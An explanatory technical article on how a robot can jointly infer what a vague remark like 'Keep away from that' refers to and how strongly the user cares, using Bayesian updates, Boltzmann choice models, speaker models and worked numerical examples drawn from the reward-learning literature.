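# Joint Bayesian Inference over Utterance Grounding and Reward Weights

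## Which feature is meant, and how much it matters

Reward learning is the part of machine learning and robotics in which a system infers what a person wants from what they do or say, so nobody has to write the goal as a formula beforehand. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the field from Kalman's 1964 work on recovering an objective from optimal behaviour through Ng and Russell's inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Early systems learned from demonstrations, and newer ones also learn from a push on the robot's arm, a choice between two options, and ordinary speech.

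Speech poses its own difficulty because people are often vague about what they are referring to. For example, if a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee between a laptop and a vase and its user says, "Keep away from that," the robot has to infer both what "that" is and how strongly the user feels about it. A mild wish for a few extra centimetres and a strong aversion to coffee near the keyboard call for quite different paths. Joint Bayesian inference over grounding and reward weights holds a probability distribution over the pair of unknowns and updates them together.

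### Features, weights and what a remark refers to

A feature is a measurable property of behaviour that the reward can depend on. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate a robot arm carrying a coffee cup. The simulated user's reward depends on four features: horizontal distance to a laptop, height above the table, distance to a person, and how upright the cup stays. The scene also contains an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which do not affect the reward. For the desk with the laptop and the vase, two features are enough: the arm's distance from each object.

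The usual assumption is that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the features:

R = w(laptop) × φ(laptop) + w(vase) × φ(vase)

Here φ(laptop) is the distance kept from the laptop, summed over the whole movement, and w(laptop) is its reward weight, which expresses how much, and in which direction, the feature matters to the user. The letter w alone denotes all the weights. A large positive w(laptop) means that the user wants the cup well clear of the laptop, zero means indifference, and a negative value means that the user wants the cup close to it. The sign depends on how the feature is defined. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite convention, with a negative weight for avoidance. It gives each of five features a weight of plus one, minus one or zero, which yields 242 distinct preferences, excluding the all-zero case.

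A linear reward simplifies a person's preferences to a short list of numbers, which a robot can learn from very little feedback. However, it cannot represent "the laptop matters only when the cup is full" unless someone adds a feature for that condition.

The utterance, u, is what the person says, in free-form words. Its grounding, g, is what those words refer to in the model, and this need not be a single object. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), 104 pairs of people played a game. One player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes, and the other, who alone could see what the shapes were worth, sent chat messages after each round. Some messages described a feature ("I think Yellow is bad"). Others were about an action the learner should have taken, or about what it had just done ("Good job"). Praise or criticism of past behaviour appeared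 in 63% of rounds, descriptions of features in 34%, and statements of the right action in only 6%. A learner that expects every remark to name a feature would therefore misread much ordinary teaching. On the desk, "that" could mean the laptop, the vase, both of them, or the swerve the arm made a second ago. If it means the swerve, the relevant features are those of the swerve.

Some of this literature uses "grounding" in a slightly different sense. Because rewards attach to behaviour, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) maps each sentence to the robot movements that would satisfy it. Sumers and colleagues go on from actions to their features, which is the sense that matters for updating weights.

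The last component is the context, x, which covers where the objects stand, what the arm was doing when the user spoke, and what the user said earlier. The same three words mean different things when the cup is drifting towards the vase and when it hangs over the keyboard.

### Learning one weight from one clear remark

If the user had said "Keep away from the laptop," only the weight would be unknown, and the learner could use Bayes' rule to update its belief about it. The learner starts with a prior, which is the probability of each possible weight before the remark. It then calculates how likely the remark would be if each weight were the true one. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the posterior, which is the learner's belief after the remark. This raises the probability of weights that made the remark likely and lowers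 the probability of the rest.

With Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, this takes one line of arithmetic. Let the prior for w(laptop) be N(0, 1), with mean 0 and variance 1, so the learner expects no particular preference but would not be surprised by a moderate one. To get a number from a remark, Sumers and colleagues score its sentiment and treat the score as a noisy measurement of the weights on whatever the remark is about. Suppose the score here is 2, on the same scale as the weights, with noise variance 1.

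The precision of a Gaussian is one divided by its variance, and precisions add. The prior and the observation each contribute 1, so the posterior has precision 2 and the variance falls from 1 to 0.5. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean, 0, and the remark's value, 2, weighted by their precisions. The weights are equal here, so the mean is 1. If the learner trusted the remark less and gave it a noise variance of 4, the posterior mean would be 0.4 and the variance 0.8. With the original noise variance of 1, a second identical remark would raise the mean from 1 to about 1.33.

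The belief about the vase stays at N(0, 1) throughout, because the remark was about the laptop. If the user instead says "Keep away from that," the measurement is still 2, but the remark does not identify which weight it applies to.

### Learning from choices

When a person pushes the arm, or picks one of two paths that the robot offers, there is no sentiment score to work from. Researchers instead use the noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model. It assumes that people tend to choose what is best by their own reward, sometimes miss, and miss more often when the options are close:

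P(c | w) = exp(β × R(c)) / [sum of exp(β × R(c′)) over all options c′]

R(c) is the reward of option c under the weights w, and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. When β is large, the person almost always picks the best option.

Path A across the desk keeps 3 units from the laptop and 1 from the vase, and path B does the reverse. A user with weights 1 for the laptop and 0.5 for the vase gets a reward of 3.5 from A and 2.5 from B. This user picks A about 73% of the time with β = 1 and about 95% with β = 3. The learner uses the same formula to infer the weights from the user's choice. If it initially assigns equal probability to the weights (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), then with β = 1, seeing the user pick A raises the probability of (1, 0.5) to about 73%. The choice gives no evidence on whether both weights are large or both small, because the difference in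 reward between the paths depends only on the gap between the weights.

Jeon and colleagues showed how widely this formula applies. For instance, a user who switches a robot off reveals a preference for the path where it stops over the one where it carries on. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) apply the formula to pushes. They work out the path that a push implies and assume that people favour high-reward paths that take little effort to impose. The linear reward and the Boltzmann model remain the standard pair in 2026, for example in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026).

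In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming a Boltzmann model for people with a systematic bias, such as short-sightedness, made the inferred reward very poor, while modeling the bias roughly correctly removed much of the error. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) adds more generally that a model that cannot explain people's behavior when their reward is known cannot recover the reward from their behavior. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, however, reports that a Boltzmann model with a learned β can approximate many systematic biases, and that setting β too high is especially harmful. A builder who keeps the Boltzmann model should therefore at least estimate β from data, and err toward a low value.

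Even with a good model of choice, demonstrations can leave an ambiguity that probably only language can resolve. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a teacher showing a robot how to carry a cup. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so it passes a laptop at varying distances, and the robot later moves uncomfortably close to the laptop. In the paper's version of the Boltzmann model, each feature has its own β, which represents how much attention the teacher paid to that feature and multiplies its weight. When β is near zero, every weight fits the demonstrations about equally well, so the robot can't tell whether the teacher didn't care about the distance to the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. A remark from the teacher can settle this if the robot knows which feature the remark is about.

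### Committing and marginalizing

A learner can handle "that" in two broad ways. It can commit to the most likely grounding and update the weights as if that grounding were certain. If the laptop seems more likely, its weight goes up by the full amount and the vase's weight does not change. Alternatively, the learner can marginalize, which means performing the update under every candidate grounding and averaging the results by their probabilities. Both weights then go up somewhat, the laptop's by more, and the learner stays less sure about each.

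Committing to one feature fails when the learner misgrounds the remark, treating it as being about a feature the user did not mean. The arm then keeps far from the laptop, which nobody asked for, and still passes too close to the vase. The learner's belief about the laptop also becomes overconfident, because the learner narrowed it based on a remark about something else.

Nonetheless, most published systems commit to one grounding, for understandable reasons. Losey and colleagues needed an update within milliseconds to seconds, while the person's hand was still on the robot. Their "one-at-a-time" rule finds the feature the person most likely meant to correct and changes only that weight, rather than the weight of every feature the push affected. *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2018) summarizes a user study in which people taught better with one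 feature at a time, especially when several features needed changing. Choosing a grounding can therefore work better than ignoring the question of which feature was meant, though the study did not include a learner that averages over possible groundings.

Recent systems use a language model to commit to a single set of relevant features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) writes down Bayes' rule for this set, but its pipeline, FLEX, then has a language model propose the single best one. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which combines steering corrections with speech, starts from an average over all possible feature masks, which are lists of zeros and ones marking the features an utterance concerns. Once the user has spoken, it replaces the average with the one mask that the language model returns. If the user says "Stay away!"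 near a cone and a puddle, that mask may mark both, with moderate confidence and a cautious change in the weights. This is less drastic than choosing the cone alone, but a single mask can represent only that the user meant both, not that the user meant one of them and it is unclear which.

Hwang and colleagues come closer to keeping the alternative readings of a command. When someone demonstrates a movement and says only "Stay away," their language model compares the movement with the shortest path and lists every clarified command that would explain the difference. Even with the demonstration, the list included the right command only 76.4% of the time, and it averaged 1.12 entries. The lists also carry no probabilities that would help a learner tell when the right command is missing.

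Marginalizing also has drawbacks. It takes more computation, needs reasonably reliable probabilities, and can make the arm detour around two objects when the user cared about only one. When one reading is nearly certain, the two methods give almost the same result, so the case for marginalizing depends on how often remarks are ambiguous and how bad a wrong guess would be.

### Why the learner cannot settle the reference first

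The robot should infer what "that" means and the reward weights together, because what a person wants bears on what they probably meant. If this user has already shown concern for a phone and a tablet, "that" is more likely to be the laptop. The inference also runs the other way. If the cup was about to clip the vase, the remark was probably about the vase, and the vase's weight should rise. *HandMeThat* (2023) builds a set of tasks around this dependence, in which a robot watches a person at work, say bottling fruit, and then receives an ambiguous request that makes sense only in light of the person's goal.

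*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) shows the same dependence in flight booking. A user says "I'd like the JetBlue flight," and that flight happens to be expensive. From the flight alone, a learner might conclude that the user likes JetBlue and high prices. But the user mentioned only the airline, which suggests that the airline matters and leaves the user's attitude to price open. The paper's speaker model, the assumed probability that a person with given weights would say a given thing, sums over the flights that the words might refer to. In the implementation, each candidate set of weights determines one best flight, so all the uncertainty about which flight the user meant comes from uncertainty about what the user wants. The full model chose correctly 12% more often, in relative terms, than models that treat language only as a description of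 actions. This is evidence that wording carries information about weights, but it does not isolate the gain from averaging.

FLEX separates the two problems by assuming that once the set of relevant features is fixed, the size of the weights has no effect on what people say. It therefore uses a remark to infer which features matter and not how much. This makes the inference much simpler, but the assumption is doubtful for the desk, since a user who is mildly fond of the vase and very worried about the laptop is far more likely to mention the laptop.

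This dependence makes it riskier to commit to one grounding. Suppose the robot wrongly takes "that" to be the laptop and raises the laptop's weight. It is then even more likely to interpret the next vague remark as being about the laptop, which reinforces the mistake. A learner with a joint posterior, one distribution over groundings and weights together, still gives the vase some probability, so a later push away from the vase can change its interpretation of the earlier remark.

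The builder of such a learner must first decide how u, g, w and x fit into one probability model. The next problems are how to update every weight under every reading while keeping the computation manageable, and how much reward the learner loses if it commits to one reading. The probabilities of the readings now come from a language model, and the builder has to check that the readings it rates at 70% are correct about 70% of the time. Pushes and later remarks may settle what the user meant without extra effort on their part. If they don't, the builder has to decide whether it is worth interrupting to ask "Do you mean the laptop?" "That" may also refer to something the robot has no feature for, such as the cable trailing across the desk, in which case every reading on its list is wrong. The last question is whether the approach works with real users, who mumble, change their minds and point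 at things while looking elsewhere.

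## Writing the joint model

Bayes' rule gives the joint posterior over groundings and weights:

p(g, w | u, x) ∝ p(u | g, w, x) × p(g | w, x) × p(w)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The learner computes the right-hand side for every combination of g and w, then rescales the results as before. The three factors follow the order in which a remark plausibly arises. A person has preferences, p(w). Something in the situation makes one topic worth raising, p(g | w, x). The person then finds words for it, p(u | g, w, x).

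The robot plans its path from the weights, so in the end it needs their distribution alone. Summing over the groundings gives it:

p(w | u, x) ∝ p(w) × Σ_g p(u | g, w, x) × p(g | w, x)

Everything after p(w) is the speaker model, p(u | w, x).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the user is equally likely to worry mostly about the laptop or mostly about the vase, and the arm is passing close to the vase. When users speak up, they mean the object that worries them most 90% of the time. A user who means the vase says "that" 60% of the time, because it is close. A user who means the laptop, which is further away, says "that" only 20% of the time and otherwise names it.

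| User worries about | "That" refers to | p(w) | p(g given w, x) | p(u given g, w, x) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| laptop | laptop | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 22.5% |
| laptop | vase | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 7.5% |
| vase | laptop | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 2.5% |
| vase | vase | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 67.5% |

The learner is now 75% sure that "that" is the vase and 70% sure that the user worries mostly about the vase. The table also records how the two answers are related, which two separate distributions would lose. If the user later makes clear that they meant the vase, the chance that they worry mostly about the laptop drops from 30% to 10%, and the learner can read this from the second and fourth rows.

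### What each factor has to supply

The prior p(w) is the learner's belief after everything it has heard so far, so the posterior from one remark becomes the prior for the next. The builder has to choose the prior for the first remark. Lin and colleagues started from a uniform prior because they had drawn their users' preferences uniformly. In the 2020 shape-collecting game, Sumers and colleagues gave each weight a variance of 25, which puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10, the range of object values that players had seen in practice.

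The factor p(g | w, x), which is easy to overlook, lets what people bring up depend on what they care about. Suppose the builder simplifies it to p(g | x) and gives the laptop and the vase 50% each. The wording in the table depends only on the object, so both kinds of user would now say "that" with probability 0.4, and the learner would learn nothing about the weights. The learner can infer the weights only if they affect either the choice of topic or what the person says about it.

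In Sumers and colleagues' game study, the reward weights w enter the model through the likelihood of what the person says. A vector f lists how strongly a message concerns each feature, and the message's sentiment score ζ is distributed as N(f · w, σ²), where f · w is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by its entry in f. Harsh words about yellow objects are likely if yellow has a very negative weight and unlikely otherwise.

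The wording factor p(u | g, w, x) is the hardest to write, because nobody has a list of everything a person might say. A sentiment score avoids the problem by discarding most of the sentence. Lin and colleagues instead treat speakers as if they chose from a fixed list of the short utterances in the training data. Abi Nader and colleagues consider it infeasible to model free-form speech directly, so they use a language model to propose, from the remark, the change in the weights that the user seems to want. The learner treats this proposal as a noisy observation of the true change.

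Treating a remark as a score or as a shift gives different results when people repeat themselves. In the earlier example, where "Keep away from the laptop" counts as a measurement of 2, the estimate goes from 0 to 1 to 1.33 and can never pass 2. If each remark instead counts as a request for a shift of 2, and the learner treats the remark and its current estimate as equally reliable, the estimate goes from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3. That makes sense if the user repeats the remark because the arm is still too close, but much less if the user is only reminding the robot. The language model in Abi Nader and colleagues' system receives the current weights as input, so it can propose a smaller shift the second time.

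### Independence assumptions

Writing p(w) instead of p(w | x) assumes that the scene is not evidence about the person's preferences. This is often slightly false. Jeon and colleagues discuss a house with a pristine carpet next to a paved path, where a robot can reasonably conclude that people have been avoiding the carpet. A vase standing alone on a cleared half of the desk may also be evidence of what the person prefers. Ignoring this evidence usually loses some information without misleading the learner.

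A more consequential assumption is that remarks are independent of one another once the weights are known. The learner can then sum over groundings for each remark separately and multiply the resulting probabilities. With four possible groundings and ten remarks, this takes 40 terms for each candidate set of weights, instead of one for each of the 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways to assign groundings to remarks.

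However, people's remarks are not independent. Lin and colleagues noticed that speakers kept mentioning the same salient features round after round, so the formula gives a fifth mention too much weight and the learner becomes overconfident. Two vague remarks in quick succession also tend to be about the same object. The learner could include the earlier remark in the context x, but that helps only if it also stores the probability of each reading of that remark.

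The formula also assumes that the weights stay fixed while the remarks come in. Abi Nader and colleagues make this assumption only within a single episode, which seems about right for coffee and laptops.

A learner can avoid the joint distribution by alternating between its two parts. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes earlier methods that refine the set of relevant features while holding the weights fixed, then refit the weights while holding the features fixed. This takes much less computation, but each step uses only a single best estimate of the other part, so the learner cannot represent the possibility in the table's 7.5% row.

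### What a grounding can be

The formula leaves open what values g may take, and this choice limits which remarks the learner can understand.

The narrowest option is to ground each remark in exactly one feature. The desk example then has two possible groundings, and a model with d features has d. This works for "Stay off the laptop" but not for "Careful with my things", which concerns both objects. After the second remark, the learner would give the laptop and the vase 50% probability each and conclude that exactly one of them matters.

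A feature mask can mark any subset of the features. The desk example has four masks: neither object, laptop only, vase only, and both. With d features there are 2^d masks, which is 64 for the six driving features that Abi Nader and colleagues use and more than a million for twenty features. Most remarks concern one or two things, so a builder can keep only the masks that mark two features or fewer, which leaves 211 for twenty features. "Careful with my things" would need an exception, such as always keeping the mask that marks everything. A mask can't express direction or amount, so "Avoid them both" and "Go nearer the vase if it keeps you off the laptop" have the same mask, and only the wording factor can distinguish them.

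Sometimes a remark refers to an action, as when a teacher in the 2020 game wrote, "Top left would have been better". The relevant features are then those of the action, in proportion to how much of each it has. Suppose the arm takes path A, which keeps 3 units from the laptop and 1 from the vase, and the user says, "Much better." Scaled to sum to one, f is (0.75, 0.25). With the same score of 2, a variance of 1 for each weight and a noise variance of 1, the estimates become 0.92 for the laptop and 0.31 for the vase. The learner thus gets information about features that nobody named, but it can't tell which feature pleased the user, who may have been thinking only of the vase. Using the action's features also doesn't work for remarks about absent objects, such as "Never take coffee near my camera" when the camera is in another room.

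The type of feedback is a different sort of variable, because it determines how to look for the target. In Sumers and colleagues' game, the types were verdicts on past behaviour, statements of the right action and descriptions of features. People mix types, so their system splits messages at punctuation, and a classifier then assigns one type to each piece. The classifier scored 0.86 out of 1, so it sometimes assigns the wrong type. Even if we know that "Keep away from that" describes a feature, "that" could still mean the laptop or the vase, so the type alone is an incomplete grounding. The natural solution is to make g a pair, type and target, and sum over both.

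### Ordering a flight or describing a taste

Lin and colleagues built a speaker model of nearly this form. In their flight-booking task, the user has weights on eight features, such as price, number of stops and airline, and sees three flights. "I'd like the JetBlue flight" may refer to one of the three or describe what the user likes in general.

Let a stand for a flight. The model assumes that the weights influence the utterance by two routes, directly and through the flight that the user has in mind. By the ordinary rules of probability,

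p(u | w, x) = Σ_a p(u | a, w, x) × p(a | w, x)

The paper then assumes that speakers are ordering with probability α and describing otherwise:

p(u | a, w, x) = α × p(u | a, x) + (1 − α) × p(u | w)

When the speaker is ordering, the words depend only on the flight and the alternatives on offer. When the speaker is describing, they depend only on the weights. Substituting the second line into the first gives

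p(u | w, x) = α × Σ_a p(u | a, x) × p(a | w, x) + (1 − α) × p(u | w)

The last term comes out of the sum because it does not involve the flight, and the probabilities of the flights add up to one. Multiplying the result by p(w) gives the posterior over the weights.

The probability p(a | w, x) that the user has flight a in mind comes from the Boltzmann model, so the model assumes that people mostly refer to flights that suit them. For p(u | a, x), the researchers train a listener that picks a flight after reading an utterance, and then assume that speakers favour utterances that would lead this listener to the right flight. A user who wants a JetBlue flight is therefore more likely to say "the JetBlue flight" if it is the only one on the list than if there are two. For p(u | w), the researchers train a second model that predicts utterances from the reward weights they describe.

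Suppose the only JetBlue flight is also the most expensive of the three, and consider three possible users who are equally likely beforehand. The first prefers cheaper flights but likes JetBlue enough to take this one. The second has no view on airlines but likes expensive flights, so would also take it. The third likes JetBlue slightly but mainly wants a cheap flight, so would take another. Suppose also that anyone ordering the JetBlue flight uses these words with probability 0.4, and that the three users would use them to describe their tastes with probabilities 0.30, 0.02 and 0.10, respectively. These numbers are invented, but the model produces the same pattern.

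| User | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes JetBlue, would rather pay less | 50% | 57% | 71% |
| No view on airlines, likes expensive flights | 50% | 34% | 5% |
| Mainly wants a cheap flight, likes JetBlue slightly | 0% | 8% | 24% |

At α = 1, the descriptive term vanishes and the learner infers the weights only from the flight that the words pick out. This is the older approach of translating language into an action and then applying inverse reinforcement learning to it. It can't distinguish the first two users, since both would book the same flight. At α = 0.5, the value that Lin and colleagues use, the learner also takes into account that the user said "JetBlue" and not "the expensive one". The mixture gives a probability for each type of remark, and in this example the learner would be about 66% sure that the user was ordering.

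The weak point is that α is a single fixed number. In the paper's example, "i like the cheap jetblue flight", the user may like JetBlue or may only be using the name to identify a cheap flight. The model's prior probabilities for these two types are the same for every user and situation, though someone setting up a long-term arrangement is surely more likely to describe their preferences. An idealised version that always picked the better of the two readings beat the fixed mixture, so a better rule could improve results.

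For the desk there is a further problem. The descriptive term p(u | w) ignores the context, which is fine for "I like JetBlue" but useless for "Keep away from that", whose meaning depends on what is nearby. A builder would have to put the context back in and sum over feature masks, written m:

p(u | w, x) = α × Σ_a p(u | a, x) × p(a | w, x) + (1 − α) × Σ_m p(u | m, w, x) × p(m | w, x)

Here "that" can be the swerve, through the first sum, or the laptop, the vase or both, through the second.

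### Speakers who choose words to help

Lin and colleagues set the balance between ordering and describing by hand. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) derives it from the speaker's goals. The paper builds on the Rational Speech Acts framework, a model from cognitive science in which speakers choose their words by considering how a listener will interpret them. Its standard example is "I ate some of the cookies". A listener concludes that some cookies are left, because a speaker who had eaten them all would have done better to say "all". In a robot example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so.

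In the 2022 paper, a guide advises a tourist who is picking mushrooms. The guide knows how much each colour and texture is worth and can either give an instruction, which names a mushroom to pick, or a description, which states the value of one feature, such as "blue is −2". The tourist will visit H patches of mushrooms, and the guide can see only the first. The guide's utility for an utterance is

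U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

U_present is the reward the tourist would get in the visible patch after hearing the utterance, and U_future is the average reward over all the patches that might come later. Only the visible patch counts when H = 1, and it makes up a quarter of the total when H = 4. The guide then chooses an utterance by the Boltzmann rule, with U in place of the reward.

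Instructions work best at a horizon of H = 1, and descriptions become more effective than instructions as H grows. In one simulated case, a guide with a short horizon directs the tourist to the spotted red mushroom, one with a longer horizon warns against blue, and one with a very long horizon praises green, although there is no green mushroom in the patch. In a joint model, the topic therefore depends on how long the person expects the robot to act alone. A user watching a single cup cross the desk will say "Keep away from that", while one about to leave the robot alone for a week is more likely to mention electronics in general.

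The listener in this model does not know the speaker's horizon H, so it gives each value a probability, infers the weights under each, and sums the results, weighted by those probabilities. This is the same marginalizing step as summing over g. Lin and colleagues sum over what the words might pick out but fix the balance between giving orders and describing, while Sumers and colleagues infer the horizon but assume that the meaning of every utterance is known. Mathematically, a learner could do both, though it would have to compute the speaker model for every combination of horizon, grounding and weights.

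Jeon and colleagues point out that a person also chooses whether to speak at all. If a user switches the robot off instead of saying something or nudging its arm, that choice is evidence that the robot was doing something badly wrong.

### What it means to leave a feature out

When the user said "Keep away from the laptop", the simple update in the earlier example did not change the belief about the vase. In a speaker model, the remark changes that belief too, because a person who cared a lot about the vase might have mentioned it instead. With the numbers from the first table, a remark that clearly concerns the laptop raises the probability that the user is a laptop worrier from 50% to 90%.

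How much we can infer from silence depends on the context. If the arm is far from the vase, a vase worrier has little reason to mention it. If laptop worriers would then talk about the laptop 95% of the time and vase worriers 80% of the time, the same remark raises the probability of a laptop worrier only to 54%.

Simpler rules ignore this dependence. One version of Sumers and colleagues' 2020 learner follows each update with a negative update to every feature the message did not mention. With live teachers, this version averaged 42.8% of the highest possible score, against 34.7% for the version without such rules and 44.3% for human learners. Some of the gain may come from the fact that it also treats neutral phrases such as "pink circles" as praise. In the desk example, the rule would lower the vase's weight every time the user complained about the laptop, which could lead to the vase being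 broken.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) interpret a user's silence more carefully in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. The user compares two options and says which features mattered. The learner assumes the other features were irrelevant to that choice, and creates new comparisons by swapping their values between the options while keeping the user's choice the same.

Suppose the user prefers path A, with distances (3, 1) from the laptop and the vase, to path B, with (1, 3), "because of the laptop". The choice alone suggests that w(laptop) is greater than w(vase). Swapping the vase distances changes the paths to (3, 3) and (1, 1), and the user is presumed to prefer the first, which suggests that w(laptop) is greater than −w(vase). Together, these imply that the laptop's weight exceeds the size of the vase's weight, whether the vase's weight is positive or negative. The explanation limits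 how much the vase matters without setting its weight to zero, which seems the right strength of conclusion.

The number of new comparisons grows quickly with the number of features. If six features go unmentioned, each choice the user makes allows 63 swaps. In simulations with mushrooms, the method helped most when only one of six features mattered, and answers from 36 people showed a similar pattern. Peng and colleagues swapped only the values that appeared in the comparison at hand. Filling in every possible value would amount to the stronger assumption that the feature never matters to this user.

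The method assumes that the learner has identified the mentioned features correctly, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge is hard when descriptions are ambiguous. If "because of that" meant the vase and the learner chose the laptop, the swapped comparisons would all mislead it. A learner that marginalizes can generate the swaps under each mask and weight them by the mask's probability.

### Do people choose their words this carefully?

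All these models assume that speakers give some thought to what the listener will conclude. People talking to a robot while doing something else may say whatever comes to mind. If so, the learner will treat accidental choices of words as meaningful.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, show that wrongly assuming a person is teaching is at least as bad as wrongly assuming they aren't. They compare a literal person, who just acts on their preferences, with a pedagogic person, who acts to teach the robot. A literal robot assumes a literal person, and a pedagogic robot assumes a pedagogic one. A literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because the teaching is designed to help it. With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as a pedagogic robot, because it has the right model. So a literal robot with a pedagogic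 person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

They also tested the robots on demonstrations from 60 people moving through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles. The literal robot was slightly more accurate even for the people who had been asked to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic model fitted only 70% of those people better than the literal model did. A mixture of the two models predicted people's behaviour much better, but using it did not improve the robot's inferences.

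Language researchers reply that the learner can be unsure how deliberate the speaker is. In simulations, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) found that a listener that assumed too long a horizon did worse than one that took the words literally, and that inferring the horizon reduced this risk. *How to talk so AI will learn* then tested listeners on 2,772 utterances from 99 people. The listener that inferred the horizon earned an average future reward of 0.94, compared with 0.79 for a literal listener and 0.83 and 0.91 for two that assumed a fixed horizon. It also slightly beat a listener that knew the true horizon, presumably because people did not follow the theory exactly.

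This is good evidence that word choice carries usable information, but the setting was favourable. Participants picked from drop-down menus after being told to choose the most helpful utterance, which invites more thought than most people give to a casual remark about coffee. The model also predicts that speakers will exaggerate when that would steer the tourist better, such as calling spots +2 when they are worth +1, but participants regularly chose the true value. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, a later paper by Sumers, Ho and colleagues, models speakers as considering both what the listener comes to believe and what the listener does.

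Some evidence suggests that people can reason this way when interpreting someone else's choice. In *Bayesian inference in dialogue*, Achimova, Eisemann and Butz had people watch someone choose an object after an ambiguous remark and guess that person's preferences. A model that carried its beliefs from one trial to the next predicted the guesses better than one that started afresh each time. But the participants had time to think about the choice, so the study offers little evidence about how carefully people speak.

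For the desk, it seems sensible to let the weights affect the choice of topic only mildly, and to keep some probability on a speaker who just names whatever the cup is about to hit. Builders should also compare speaker models by how often each one leads to the right weights after an ambiguous remark like "Keep away from that". Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what they want. A speaker model might gain most of its predictive score from how people phrase clear remarks, such as "Keep off the laptop", which the learner would understand anyway.

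## Computing the update, and what committing to one reading loses

Suppose "that" has a 60% chance of meaning the laptop and a 40% chance of meaning the vase, given the wording and the scene. As in the earlier example of a clear remark, each weight has the prior N(0, 1), and "Keep away from that" acts as a measurement of the weight it concerns, with value 2 and noise variance 1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the user's choice of topic does not depend on the weights. The remark is still evidence about the weights because they affect how strongly the user speaks.

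### The update by hand

The learner performs one update for each reading, or candidate grounding. If "that" is the laptop, w(laptop) becomes N(1, 0.5) and w(vase) stays at N(0, 1). If "that" is the vase, w(vase) becomes N(1, 0.5) and w(laptop) stays at N(0, 1). The learner's belief is a mixture of these two results, with probability 0.6 for the laptop reading and 0.4 for the vase reading.

The learner also has to check whether the remark was more likely under one reading than the other. For either object, its predictive distribution for the score was N(0, 2), where the variance is the sum of the prior and noise variances. A score of 2 is therefore equally likely under both readings, so the probabilities of the readings don't change.

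A learner that commits to the laptop ends with mean weights of 1 for the laptop and 0 for the vase. A learner that marginalizes averages the results of the two readings, weighted by their probabilities, and gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 for the laptop and 0.4 for the vase.

The variance of a mixture has two parts: the average variance within the readings, and the spread between their means. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the general formula in a chapter on tracking moving objects, where a robot has to decide which sensor detection belongs to which object:

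Σ = sum over readings k of p_k × [Σ_k + (μ_k − μ)(μ_k − μ)ᵀ]

Here μ_k and Σ_k are the mean and covariance under reading k, and μ is the overall mean. On the desk this gives

variance of w(laptop) = (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) + 0.24 = 0.94

variance of w(vase) = (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1) + 0.24 = 1.04

The 0.24 is 0.6 × 0.4 × 1², the variance due to the gap between a mean of 1 and a mean of 0. It raises the variance of the vase's weight above its value before the user spoke. The increase is correct, because the learner's prior put the weight near 0 and its posterior gives a 40% chance that the weight is nearer 1.

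The covariance between the two weights is −0.24. The weights are independent within each reading, so the covariance arises only because the remark raised one weight or the other, but not both. If the laptop's weight turns out to be high, the remark was probably about the laptop, and there is less reason to think the vase matters. The sum of the weights has the same distribution, N(1, 1.5), under both readings. So the learner knows fairly well how much the user cares about the two objects together, but knows much less about how that concern divides between them.

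### The expected error from committing

We can measure a learner's error as the squared difference between its estimate and the true weight, summed over both weights. The expected error is lowest when the estimate is the posterior mean, where it equals the total variance of the posterior. Any other estimate increases the expected error by its squared distance from that mean.

If the laptop has probability p, the posterior mean is (p, 1 − p) and the committed estimate is (1, 0). The extra error is

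(1 − p)² + (1 − p)² = 2(1 − p)²

The extra error from committing to one reading is 0.32 at p = 0.6 and 0.02 at p = 0.9. The formula assumes that the remark shifts the weight it concerns by 1. For a shift of δ, the extra error is 2δ²(1 − p)², so doubling the shift quadruples the extra error. The table gives the total expected error for three learners, including one that ignores the remark and keeps its estimate at (0, 0).

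| Probability of the laptop | Ignore the remark | Commit to the laptop | Marginalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 2.50 | 2.30 | 1.98 |
| 0.7 | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| 0.8 | 2.50 | 1.90 | 1.82 |
| 0.9 | 2.50 | 1.70 | 1.68 |

A learner that knew what the user meant would have an error of 1.50, so the remark can reduce the error by at most 1.00. At p = 0.6, marginalizing over the readings reduces it by 0.52, and committing to one reading by only 0.20.

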